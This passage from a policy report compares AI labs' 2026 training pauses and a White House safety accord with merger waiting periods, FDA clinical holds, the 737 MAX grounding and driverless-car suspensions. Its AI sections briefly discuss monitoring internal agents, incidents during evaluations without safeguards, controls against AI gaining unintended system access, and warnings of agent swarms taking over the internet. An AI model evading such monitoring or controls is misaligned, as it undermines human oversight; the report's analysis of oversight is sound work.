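| Anthropic, freeze in April | Not published | At least 4 months later | Managers' decision |
| Anthropic, training pause in summer | Not published | While some work was still paused | Managers' decision |
| OpenAI, two-week training pause | About 2 months | By late July, in full on 18 August | Managers' decision |
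| OpenAI, limits on Astra | A few days | Next day | Published threshold |
| OpenAI, pause in September | 5 days | Same day | Managers' decision |

Managers' discretion has advantages. None of the published thresholds covered accidental training on a model's reasoning, so a company that waited for a threshold to be crossed would have kept going. But discretion also lets managers continue for any reason. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

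### Models at work before their assessment

A developer's own staff may have used a model for months before its release, which is a natural time to assess it because the developer then has a finished product and must decide whether to release it. When OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it had to pause a significant number of projects because their computing environments did not meet the new controls. Some of that work had presumably been under way in weaker environments before anyone knew how capable the model was.

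Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a developer has to train a model at least partly before testing it. Testing is also risky in itself. The incidents Anthropic reported on 30 July all happened during evaluations, when the models were running without their usual safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. Anthropic had monitored internal coding agents and many training runs, but it usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation records afterwards. It now admits that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

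A developer can shorten the gap by testing unfinished versions during training. It can also keep every new model in its most secure environment until the tests are complete. OpenAI moved in this direction in August, when it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, including ordinary internal work. This precaution slows research on models that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delay from its new security requirements. But a developer that waits for the test results before restricting a model may already have used it to write code for its successor.

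### Why a company hesitates to stop alone

Axios compared the laboratories' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In the invented version below, two laboratories each decide whether to pause. The first number in each cell is laboratory A's benefit, and the second is laboratory B's.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

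If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. B's promise to pause helps only if A can check that B is keeping it, but a training run inside a private data centre is hard to see from outside.

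The events of 2026 only partly fit this account. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training without any agreement, while both were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more careful, while trying not to fall so far behind that customers would leave. A short pause also does little harm to a company with a comfortable lead. If a laboratory is three months ahead, a two-week pause uses up about a sixth of its lead. A six-month pause would erase the lead and put it behind, and no company paused for that long.

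### Calls for coordinated pacing

In June 2026, Anthropic began to argue publicly for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause AI development together. It did so in an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute. Quartz (2026) reported that they were concerned AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors without human involvement.

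On 28 July, employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but did not call for an immediate halt. More than 1,200 people signed, according to Fortune (2026), including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours.

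Amodei went further on 12 September and called for development to slow. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Anthropic committed to working with independent evaluators, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Such evaluators could ease the prisoner's dilemma by confirming to a rival or a government that a company had stopped.

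Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, took the opposite side. He urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia earns more when laboratories build faster, though that does not make Huang's argument wrong. Anthropic could also benefit from a slowdown that held back its rivals.

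American competition law is a further obstacle, as Felstead (2026) discusses in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. The law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay better products resembles an agreement to limit supply. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that the ban protected public safety, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

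Amodei therefore asked the US government for a waiver. A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, does not need one. The legal risk arises when companies agree on a shared threshold or restart date, which are the terms that would let each company rely on the others.

### The White House accord

The government did not take up the idea of a slowdown. On the weekend of OpenAI's September pause, Condon reported that President Trump had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk.

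The accord asks each company to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee evaluate the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord also covers protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems. None of these steps requires a company to pause when a model reaches a particular level, or gives anyone outside the company the power to stop it.

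*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee it. It adds that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's measures. On the day of the signing, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) described the accord's scope and enforcement as unclear. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

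The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law. Until then, the audits are its most useful part, because better checks inside a company could shorten the detection stage. An auditor can establish more about a pause if the company has written down a threshold and a restart condition in advance, because the auditor can compare them with the test results and the dates. If managers only promised to stop when they thought it necessary, the auditor can report little more than the managers' own judgment that a pause was unnecessary.

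## Have mandatory waiting periods worked for mergers and medicines?

American law requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must also wait 30 days. Neither wait depends on a complaint, unlike the automatic stay in federal procurement, which requires a protest from a losing bidder. Both waits are decades old. In 2001 Congress exempted many smaller deals from the merger rule, which created an unplanned test of it.

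### Why suing after a merger failed

Before 1976 the government could already challenge a merger that reduced competition, but companies did not have to announce their plans or wait. Some closed the deal before officials heard of it, which lawyers called a midnight merger. In the best-known case, El Paso Natural Gas, the sole supplier of natural gas to California, bought a pipeline company that wanted to compete there. After seven years of litigation, the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to sell the business "without delay", but the sale took another ten years. By one estimate, El Paso earned $10 million a year from the purchase while it owned the company. William Baer, then head of competition at the FTC, recalled in 1996 that the case was the leading example when Congress debated a new law.

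Congress found that a case brought after a merger was completed took five to six years on average. By then the merged company had usually combined the two firms' technology and trademarks and moved or dismissed staff. Baer also cited a study showing that the government challenged 167 mergers from 1956 to 1971 but asked for a preliminary injunction in only 50. He inferred that officials had learned of most of the others too late to seek one, although in some cases they may have had other reasons for not asking.

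In *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?* (1969), the economist Kenneth Elzinga examined what the government achieved in 39 merger cases that it had won or the company had settled. He used court and agency files to check whether the business that the company gave up became independent of its former owner, whether it could survive as a competitor, and how long this took. The thesis behind the study, his *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases* (1967), rated the remedy successful in 6 cases, sufficient in 4, deficient in 8 and unsuccessful in 21. The remedy was therefore deficient or unsuccessful in about three-quarters of the cases, even before he counted the delay.

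Counting the delay made the results worse. Baer puts the failure rate at 90 per cent, which leaves four good outcomes. In three of those, the government had stopped the merger before it was completed. Four cases are too few for a firm comparison, and the ratings depend on one researcher's judgement. But the government was winning about 90 per cent of its merger cases at the time, so a lack of legal victories cannot explain the poor results.

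In 1969 the FTC began requiring advance notice of some mergers. It had no power to make the companies wait, so they could close the deal while its staff were still gathering evidence. The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 required both notice and a waiting period.

### The present waiting period

The Act now generally covers deals worth at least $134 million, though some larger ones are exempt. Both companies file information with the FTC and the Department of Justice, one of which reviews the deal. They must then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer made directly to shareholders.

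If the reviewers are worried, they can send a "second request" for more documents and data. In most deals, the companies then have to wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied. A company that supplies its documents slowly now delays its own merger, which reverses the incentive El Paso had. To stop the deal for longer, the agency normally has to ask a court for a preliminary injunction, so the automatic wait mainly gives it time to prepare that case.

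Companies reported 2,006 transactions to the agencies in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and the agencies took 18 enforcement actions, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ and FTC Issue Fiscal Year 2025 Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* (2026). The agencies sent second requests in only 41 transactions, about 2 per cent, according to the National Law Review.

If the waiting period expires without government action, the companies may complete the merger within the following year. The government can still sue, because expiry does not count as approval. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the purchase, and lost in the trial court in November 2025. By then, TikTok had transformed the market the judge had to assess. Wolters Kluwer's *Unwinding Investigated Consummated Mergers* reports that such suits have become rare since 1976 and argues that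 using them regularly would upset the balance Congress struck.

A company that closes a merger before the waiting period ends risks a penalty of up to $53,088 a day. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because the buyers had taken control of parts of the target's business during the wait.

### What happened when Congress exempted smaller deals

In 2001 Congress abruptly raised the merger notification threshold from about $15 million to $50 million. The legal test for an unlawful merger stayed the same, and the agencies could still challenge any deal they heard about. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used this change to measure the effect of mandatory notice and waiting periods.

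Wollmann studied mergers from 1994 to 2011 and made three comparisons at once: before and after 2001, newly exempt deals and larger deals that still needed notice, and mergers between competitors and other mergers. Suppose, with invented figures, that competitors' mergers rose by 40 per cent among newly exempt deals while other mergers rose by 10 per cent. Among larger deals, the increases were 15 and 10 per cent. The estimated effect is then

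(40 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 25 percentage points.

Subtracting the other mergers removes the effect of anything that encouraged small deals in general, such as cheap credit, and subtracting the larger deals does the same for anything that encouraged competitors of every size to merge.

Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates that there were 324 extra mergers between competitors a year. The estimate barely changed when he left out software companies or deals above $150 million. Most of the extra mergers were probably ones that the companies would not have attempted if they had expected a review, since the agencies had blocked only about 13 mergers a year, of all sizes, before 2001.

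Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts Wollmann's study design but objects to the conclusions that others drew from it. Wollmann treated companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, so a funeral home in Ohio counts as a competitor of one in Oregon. These industries are often more than ten times as large as the markets that antitrust agencies examine. The data also cannot separate harmful mergers from harmless ones whose owners wanted to avoid the expense and uncertainty of a review. Wollmann acknowledges the same limitation regarding costs and benefits.

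Wollmann's later study of American dialysis clinics, *How to Get Away with Merger*, answers much of this objection, at least for one industry. Patients need treatment several times a week, so clinics compete locally, and two that are worth a few million dollars each may be the only ones in their area. The study covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report roughly half of them. When a reportable purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made buyers give up the clinic at rates of up to nearly 90 per cent. For exempt purchases the rate stayed close to zero, even where the buyer gained a local monopoly.

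Patients fared worse after exempt purchases that greatly increased market concentration. Survival, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 2 percentage points from 86 per cent, and hospitalisation rose by 4 points from 64 per cent. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the agencies an extra $10 million. The benefit figure comes from a model that puts a dollar value on years of life. The calculation leaves out the companies' filing costs, but these would have to reach about $2.1 billion to cancel the estimated benefit.

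The 2001 change shows that removing notice and waiting can nearly end enforcement, even when officials keep their power to sue, and that companies respond by proposing more of the deals that reviewers would have examined. It can't show how much the wait contributed by itself, because Congress removed both duties together. The FTC's experience after 1969 suggests that notice achieves little without a wait, and a wait would be almost impossible to enforce if companies didn't have to report their deals.

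Notification thresholds also give companies a reason to choose deals they don't have to report. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. Microsoft did not report the deal as a merger, and the FTC reportedly began examining whether Microsoft had structured it to avoid review.

### Illumina closes its purchase of Grail

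Companies may not complete a deal covered by the EU's merger rules until the European Commission has cleared it. Illumina, an American company that makes DNA-sequencing machines, bought Grail without waiting for that clearance. It had agreed in September 2020 to pay about $8 billion for Grail, which was developing a blood test for many types of cancer. Grail's competitors also needed Illumina's machines, and regulators feared that Illumina would favour Grail over them.

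The FTC sued to block Illumina's purchase of Grail in March 2021. In April the European Commission took up the case at the request of France and several other countries, although Grail had no European sales and the deal fell below every notification threshold in Europe. The FTC then dropped its request for a preliminary injunction, because the EU standstill already barred the companies from completing the deal. Illumina completed it anyway on 18 August 2021, while the EU review was still under way. It argued that the Commission had no jurisdiction and that the agreement would expire before the review ended.

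The European Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate, prohibited the merger in September 2022, and fined Illumina €432 million in July 2023 for completing it before the review ended. It found that Illumina had weighed the likely fine against the fee it would owe Grail if the deal collapsed, so a large company can evidently treat the fine for breaking a standstill as a business expense.

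In the United States, the FTC ordered Illumina to sell Grail in April 2023. An appeals court sent the order back in December because the FTC had applied the wrong test to Illumina's promise to supply Grail's rivals. The court found substantial evidence for the rest of the FTC's case. Two days later, Illumina announced that it would give up Grail, which became an independent company in June 2024, 34 months after the purchase. The separation was possible partly because the two businesses had never combined.

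In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission had no power to review the deal, and the Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine. The standstill that Illumina had broken was therefore unlawful, but the ruling came ten weeks after Illumina had divested Grail.

### Thirty days before a drug trial

Before a company first gives an unapproved drug to people in the United States, it normally has to send its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives these documents, unless the agency allows an earlier start or imposes a clinical hold. A hold can cover the whole trial or only part of it, such as the highest dose.

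The FDA can put a trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the company has not supplied enough information to judge the danger. The agency doesn't have to prove that the drug is harmful. It can also halt a running trial that produces worrying results. That power is separate from any stopping rules the investigators have written into the trial.

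Lapteva and Pariser (2016), in *Investigational New Drug Applications*, found that the FDA put on hold 125 of the 1,410 new applications its drug centre received in one year, or about 9 per cent. It is harder to establish how many holds the FDA eventually lifts, because the agency generally may not disclose that an application for an unapproved drug exists. Outsiders learn of most holds from the companies, which have more reason to announce that a trial has resumed than to explain why they abandoned it.

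In October 2024 the FDA put a hold on Novavax's planned late-stage trial of a combined Covid-19 and influenza vaccine, because a participant in an earlier trial had reported nerve damage. Further medical information changed the diagnosis to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease with no known link to vaccination, and the FDA lifted the hold after less than four weeks. In hindsight the hold was unnecessary, but it did much less harm than giving thousands of people a vaccine that damaged nerves would have done.

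A review before the first dose can also miss a danger. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving an experimental antibody in a trial that the British regulator had authorised. The investigators gave the drug to all six within a couple of hours, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others.

### Selling a drug before the evidence is complete

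Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases earlier. A company can win approval by showing an effect, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial, but it can sell the drug before the result is known.

Some of these approvals have helped patients a great deal. Imatinib, which turned a deadly leukaemia into a disease that most patients survive for many years, came to market this way in 2001. But when Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 cancer uses that the FDA had approved on this basis between 2013 and 2017, they found that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them after more than five years. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 35 of 104 drug applications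 with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed an original completion date.

Makena shows how long it could take to withdraw a drug. The FDA approved the injection in February 2011 for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. In the trial behind the approval, 37 per cent of women who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those who received a placebo. The company still had to show that the drug made babies healthier.

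The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women and found no benefit. In the Makena group, 11.0 per cent of women gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent in the placebo group, and the Makena group's babies were no healthier. The first results appeared in March 2019, eight years after the approval.

The approval had slowed the trial. American doctors could already prescribe Makena, so their patients had little reason to accept a one-in-three chance of a placebo. About three-quarters of the participants therefore came from other countries. The manufacturer then argued that the trial could not rule out a benefit in the United States, because these women faced a lower risk than typical American patients.

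| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to trial results | February 2011 to March 2019 | 97 months |
| Results to proposed withdrawal | March 2019 to October 2020 | 19 months |
| Proposal to withdrawal | October 2020 to April 2023 | 30 months |

Makena stayed on sale throughout the withdrawal process. Its manufacturer insisted on a hearing, which took place two years after the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal. Outside advisers at the hearing voted 14 to 1 against the drug. In March 2023 the company offered to withdraw Makena gradually, but the FDA ended its approval on 6 April, with immediate effect.

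In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and required companies to report on their progress every six months. It also created a quicker procedure for withdrawal, which replaces the formal hearing with written explanations, a meeting and public comment. If that procedure had cut the last stage for Makena to six months, it would have saved 24 of the 146 months. The power to demand an earlier trial could save far more, because most of the time went on getting the evidence. The law still doesn't suspend sales automatically when a confirmatory trial fails or misses its deadline.

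### What the waiting costs

Most of the burden falls on companies that have done nothing wrong. The merger agencies received about 111 notifications for each enforcement action in 2025, and in Lapteva and Pariser's sample, about 11 companies applied for each one that received a hold. Thirty days is short compared with the years it takes to develop a drug, but it matters more to a company that is running out of money and needs a buyer.

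Officials can shorten the wait for harmless mergers. In the mid-1990s, they released well over half of notified deals early, after about 15 days on average. The agencies suspended early releases in February 2021 and resumed them four years later. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are Almost Back* describes their recovery. Extended reviews take much longer. The FTC's investigation of Time Warner's purchase of Turner Broadcasting, for example, took almost a year and ended in a settlement.

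A long suspension also gives officials bargaining power. Baer dismissed the complaint that the FTC used this power to extract settlements, noting that in 20 years a court had only once had to decide whether a company had complied with a second request. But companies in a hurry to close have no time for such lawsuits, so the lack of them is weak reassurance. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happens, because the agencies published statements on only a fraction of the extended investigations that closed in 2025, according to Akin's *Agency Time Report* (2026).

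Preparing a merger filing also takes time. A longer form took effect in February 2025, and the FTC estimated that it would add 68 hours of work to an average filing. A federal court in Texas struck the form down a year later, and the agency went back to accepting the old one after failing to get the ruling delayed, according to Mondaq's *What's Old Is New Again* (2026).

The agencies' main constraint is staff. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) estimates that officials challenge American retail mergers they expect to raise prices by more than 8 to 9 per cent. A modestly stricter standard would stop more harmful mergers and block hardly any beneficial ones, but it would significantly increase the agencies' work.

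When the work exceeds the staff, the legal default decides the outcome.

| Activity | If reviewers do nothing |
|---|---|
| Notified US merger | The companies may close after 30 days |
| US merger after a second request | The companies may close 30 days after both comply |
| New drug trial | The trial may begin after 30 days |
| Drug trial on clinical hold | The trial stays stopped |
| Drug with accelerated approval | Sales continue |

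Merger filings surged in 2021, and the FTC could not finish its investigations by the deadline. It began sending companies letters warning that it was still investigating and that they would close their deals at their own risk. The letters did not block any deals, but they left companies with less of the certainty that the deadline had given them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a group that favours free enterprise, complained that the FTC's procedural changes that year amounted to "a new tax on merger activity" and would discourage harmless deals as well as harmful ones.

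If the default were reversed, applicants would have to wait for approval, so a backlog would hurt them instead. The FDA's rules work this way only after the agency has put a trial on hold. Once the company has responded to every objection, the FDA is supposed to answer within 30 days, but the trial cannot resume until the agency allows it. If the FDA lost many of its reviewers, new trials could therefore begin without a proper check, while trials on hold would remain stopped even after companies had corrected the faults.

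## Have aircraft and driverless cars been grounded in time?

The waiting periods for mergers and drug trials apply before the activity begins, but a machine already carrying passengers usually stays in service after a fault appears until an official decides to stop it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft type within hours. It did not ground Boeing's 737 MAX until 135 days after the first crash and three days after the second, which killed 157 people.

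### The first crash and the risk estimate

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air had failed. Its false readings triggered MCAS, a program that pushes the nose down when that angle is too steep, more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep the nose up. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's approval. The FAA had also delegated final approval of MCAS to Boeing, and the FAA's certification engineers first reviewed the program in detail after the crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

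On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots to use an existing emergency procedure if the nose kept dropping. The order did not mention MCAS. Boeing began rewriting the software, and the planes kept flying.

FAA engineers then estimated the remaining risk in an analysis dated 3 December. Without a fix to MCAS, they expected more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 planes, or about one every two years, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

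But the FAA was deciding only about the months before the fix, which it expected by July 2019. Spread evenly, 15 crashes in 4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years is one crash per 9,600. About 350 planes flying for seven months add up to roughly 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of a crash before July was about

200 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 2 per cent.

This is a rough calculation, not the FAA's own, but it makes the decision to wait easier to understand.

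The estimate's weak point was its assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would react correctly. If ten in 100 had failed, the chance of a crash before July would have been roughly 20 per cent. Boeing had reason to doubt this assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance allows four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it had told the FAA. One pilot's result can't establish a failure rate, but it should have prompted more tests.

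The FAA later played down its estimate, saying it had used the analysis to validate its earlier order, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause at the time. He later acknowledged in writing that the agency had known a faulty sensor set off MCAS.

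The temporary measure also had no end date. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the new software might take six weeks, which meant early January. By March the target was 12 April. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes between the two crashes, so more people were at risk while the repair was delayed. FAA safety orders often set a deadline for a repair. If this one had barred planes without the new software from flying after January, and other countries had followed it, the second crash would probably not have happened.

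### Three days in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on Sunday 10 March 2019. Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing recommended grounding the 737 Max because the two accidents looked alike. Senior officials chose to wait for better data, partly because some early evidence pointed to different causes, according to Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*, which describes a 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

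On 12 March one engineer estimated in a draft analysis that the risk was over 13 times the agency's guideline. An official noted that this implied a 25 per cent chance of an accident within 60 days, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. Managers never reviewed the draft, because it lacked detailed flight data.

If the draft was right, three more days of normal flying carried about a 1.4 per cent risk of a crash. At 157 deaths per crash, that meant about two expected deaths, compared with three days of cancelled flights if the planes were grounded. Grounding was also the easier choice to reverse, since the FAA could have let the planes fly again as soon as the data pointed to another cause.

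Regulators elsewhere acted with less information. The Irish Aviation Authority's *IAA Statement* (2019) suspended flights from 3 p.m. on 12 March, citing the loss of two aircraft in recent months. Four hours later the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, did the same. Its *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019) explained that similar causes "cannot be excluded". That evening the FAA announced that it had found no basis for a grounding and that no other authority had given it data that would justify one. It kept the planes flying because nobody had yet demonstrated a common cause, which EASA had not required.

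American law did not require the FAA to wait for that demonstration. The agency's administrator can issue an order with immediate effect after finding a safety emergency, and a court can review the order afterwards, as one did with the deepwater drilling ban. The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited only "some similarities" that made a shared cause worth investigating. Perez distinguishes between the authority to stop a system, the evidence that triggers a stop, and whose knowledge counts. The FAA had the authority throughout, but it acted late because its managers wanted more evidence than the law required and gave too little weight to their own engineers' judgement.

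The FAA got much of that evidence from Boeing. On the morning of 13 March, the company showed the FAA's head of safety the overlaid flight paths of both planes. It also described a part from the wreckage indicating that the wing flaps were up, a condition for MCAS to activate. He went straight to the acting administrator and recommended a grounding, which the FAA announced at 3 p.m. By then, Boeing had recommended suspending the worldwide fleet, and at least 42 other countries had acted, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*.

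No MAX crashed during those three days. People died because of the delay over the winter, when no foreign regulator grounded the plane either. The inspector general concluded that the FAA had followed its normal process in March but that the process was outdated. According to HSToday, the FAA agreed to document how it makes such decisions.

### Two faster groundings

The FAA had moved much faster in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) identifies this as the agency's previous grounding of a new aircraft type. On 7 January, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in an empty 787 at Boston's airport. On 16 January, a battery failure forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the type that day, nine days after the fire and before anyone had died.

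The evidence was easier to interpret than in 2018. Investigators had two burnt batteries, and nobody could blame the pilots. Boeing had predicted fewer than one battery failure with smoke per 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had two in fewer than 100,000 hours. Only about 50 of the planes were in service, so grounding them was also cheaper.

The 787 returned to service in April 2013, although investigators still did not know why the batteries had failed. Boeing had better separated the battery cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The FAA accepted that a battery might fail again, provided the box contained the failure.

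In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded the 171 planes with the same type of panel. It let them return after inspections, the first within three weeks. The FAA could leave other MAX planes flying because the airlines knew exactly which planes had the panel.

### Twenty months to return the MAX

The 2019 grounding order did not specify a repair or an end date. It applied until the FAA administrator found it no longer necessary, so the FAA and Boeing worked out what was required to resume flights while the planes were grounded. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the main steps. Investigations identified seven safety issues, and Boeing redesigned the software to use both flight control computers at once. Crews from four airlines tested the workload, regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU helped evaluate the training, and the public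 could comment on the design changes. FAA Administrator Steve Dickson flew the plane himself in September 2020.

The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 616 days, but its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective work on each existing plane before it flew again, and new training for pilots. The agency also kept the power to inspect each newly built MAX instead of delegating that to Boeing.

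In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the 737 MAX grounding at more than $18 billion. The delay was partly useful, because it gave Boeing and the FAA time to find wiring that broke safety rules, and rags and tools in the fuel tanks of about half the undelivered planes that Boeing inspected. These problems hadn't caused the crashes, and they might have gone undiscovered if a quick software fix had ended the grounding.

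The FAA has continued to rely on pilots while it waits for some repairs. In a later report, the inspector general urged the agency to warn pilots about an engine part that can let smoke into the MAX's cockpit, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The inspector general also warned that the repair job was growing as Boeing built more planes.

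### Cruise and the missing video

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. Bloomberg News reported that the DMV learned of the dragging from the federal road-safety agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 11 days later and 22 days after the collision. If officials had seen the full video on 3 October and taken the same 11 days, they would have acted by 14 October.

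*Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* paraphrases Cruise as responding that it had shared the material "proactively and swiftly". A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not point it out. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

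The DMV could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate. Officials could suspend the permit without going to a judge if they found that the cars were unsafe or that the company had misrepresented safety information, and they found both. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, and the DMV then had to hold one within 21 days, but the suspension stayed in force meanwhile. The company had to prove that it had corrected the faults before it could restart. In a lawsuit, the DMV would have had to prove its case first while the taxis kept running.

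A regulator with the power to suspend a licence may still act slowly if it must hold a hearing first. The same department accused Tesla in July 2022 of misleading customers about its driver-assistance software and sought to suspend its licences to make and sell cars. The decision came more than three years later, in December 2025, and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales.

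The DMV also had a milder option with Cruise. In August 2023, a day after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, it asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. In October it stopped only the driverless cars. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* confirmed that Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Cruise considered the October accident extremely rare, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. A narrower limit might have been enough, but officials would have had to trust the company's data to design one.

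Cruise halted its driverless cars across the United States within days of the DMV's order, although the order covered only California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Tesla's recall by software update

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, does not approve car models before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars. To force a recall, NHTSA has to show a safety defect or a breach of its standards, in court if necessary. Most manufacturers agree to a recall before they are forced to, often after long negotiations.

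NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In December 2023, 28 months later, Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, though it did not accept the agency's analysis. The recall was a software update that added more prominent warnings and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. No car had to leave the road, and owners could keep using Autopilot before and after the update.

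Updating cars remotely is much faster than calling them into a garage, but this update did not clearly solve the problem. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether it worked, and soon afterwards cited 20 crashes involving updated cars. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. The agency can't tell from 20 crashes among two million cars whether the crash rate fell, because it would also need to know how far people drove with Autopilot on. Still, crashes in updated cars are a reason not to treat a completed recall as good evidence that the danger has gone.

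### Waymo and California's newer rules

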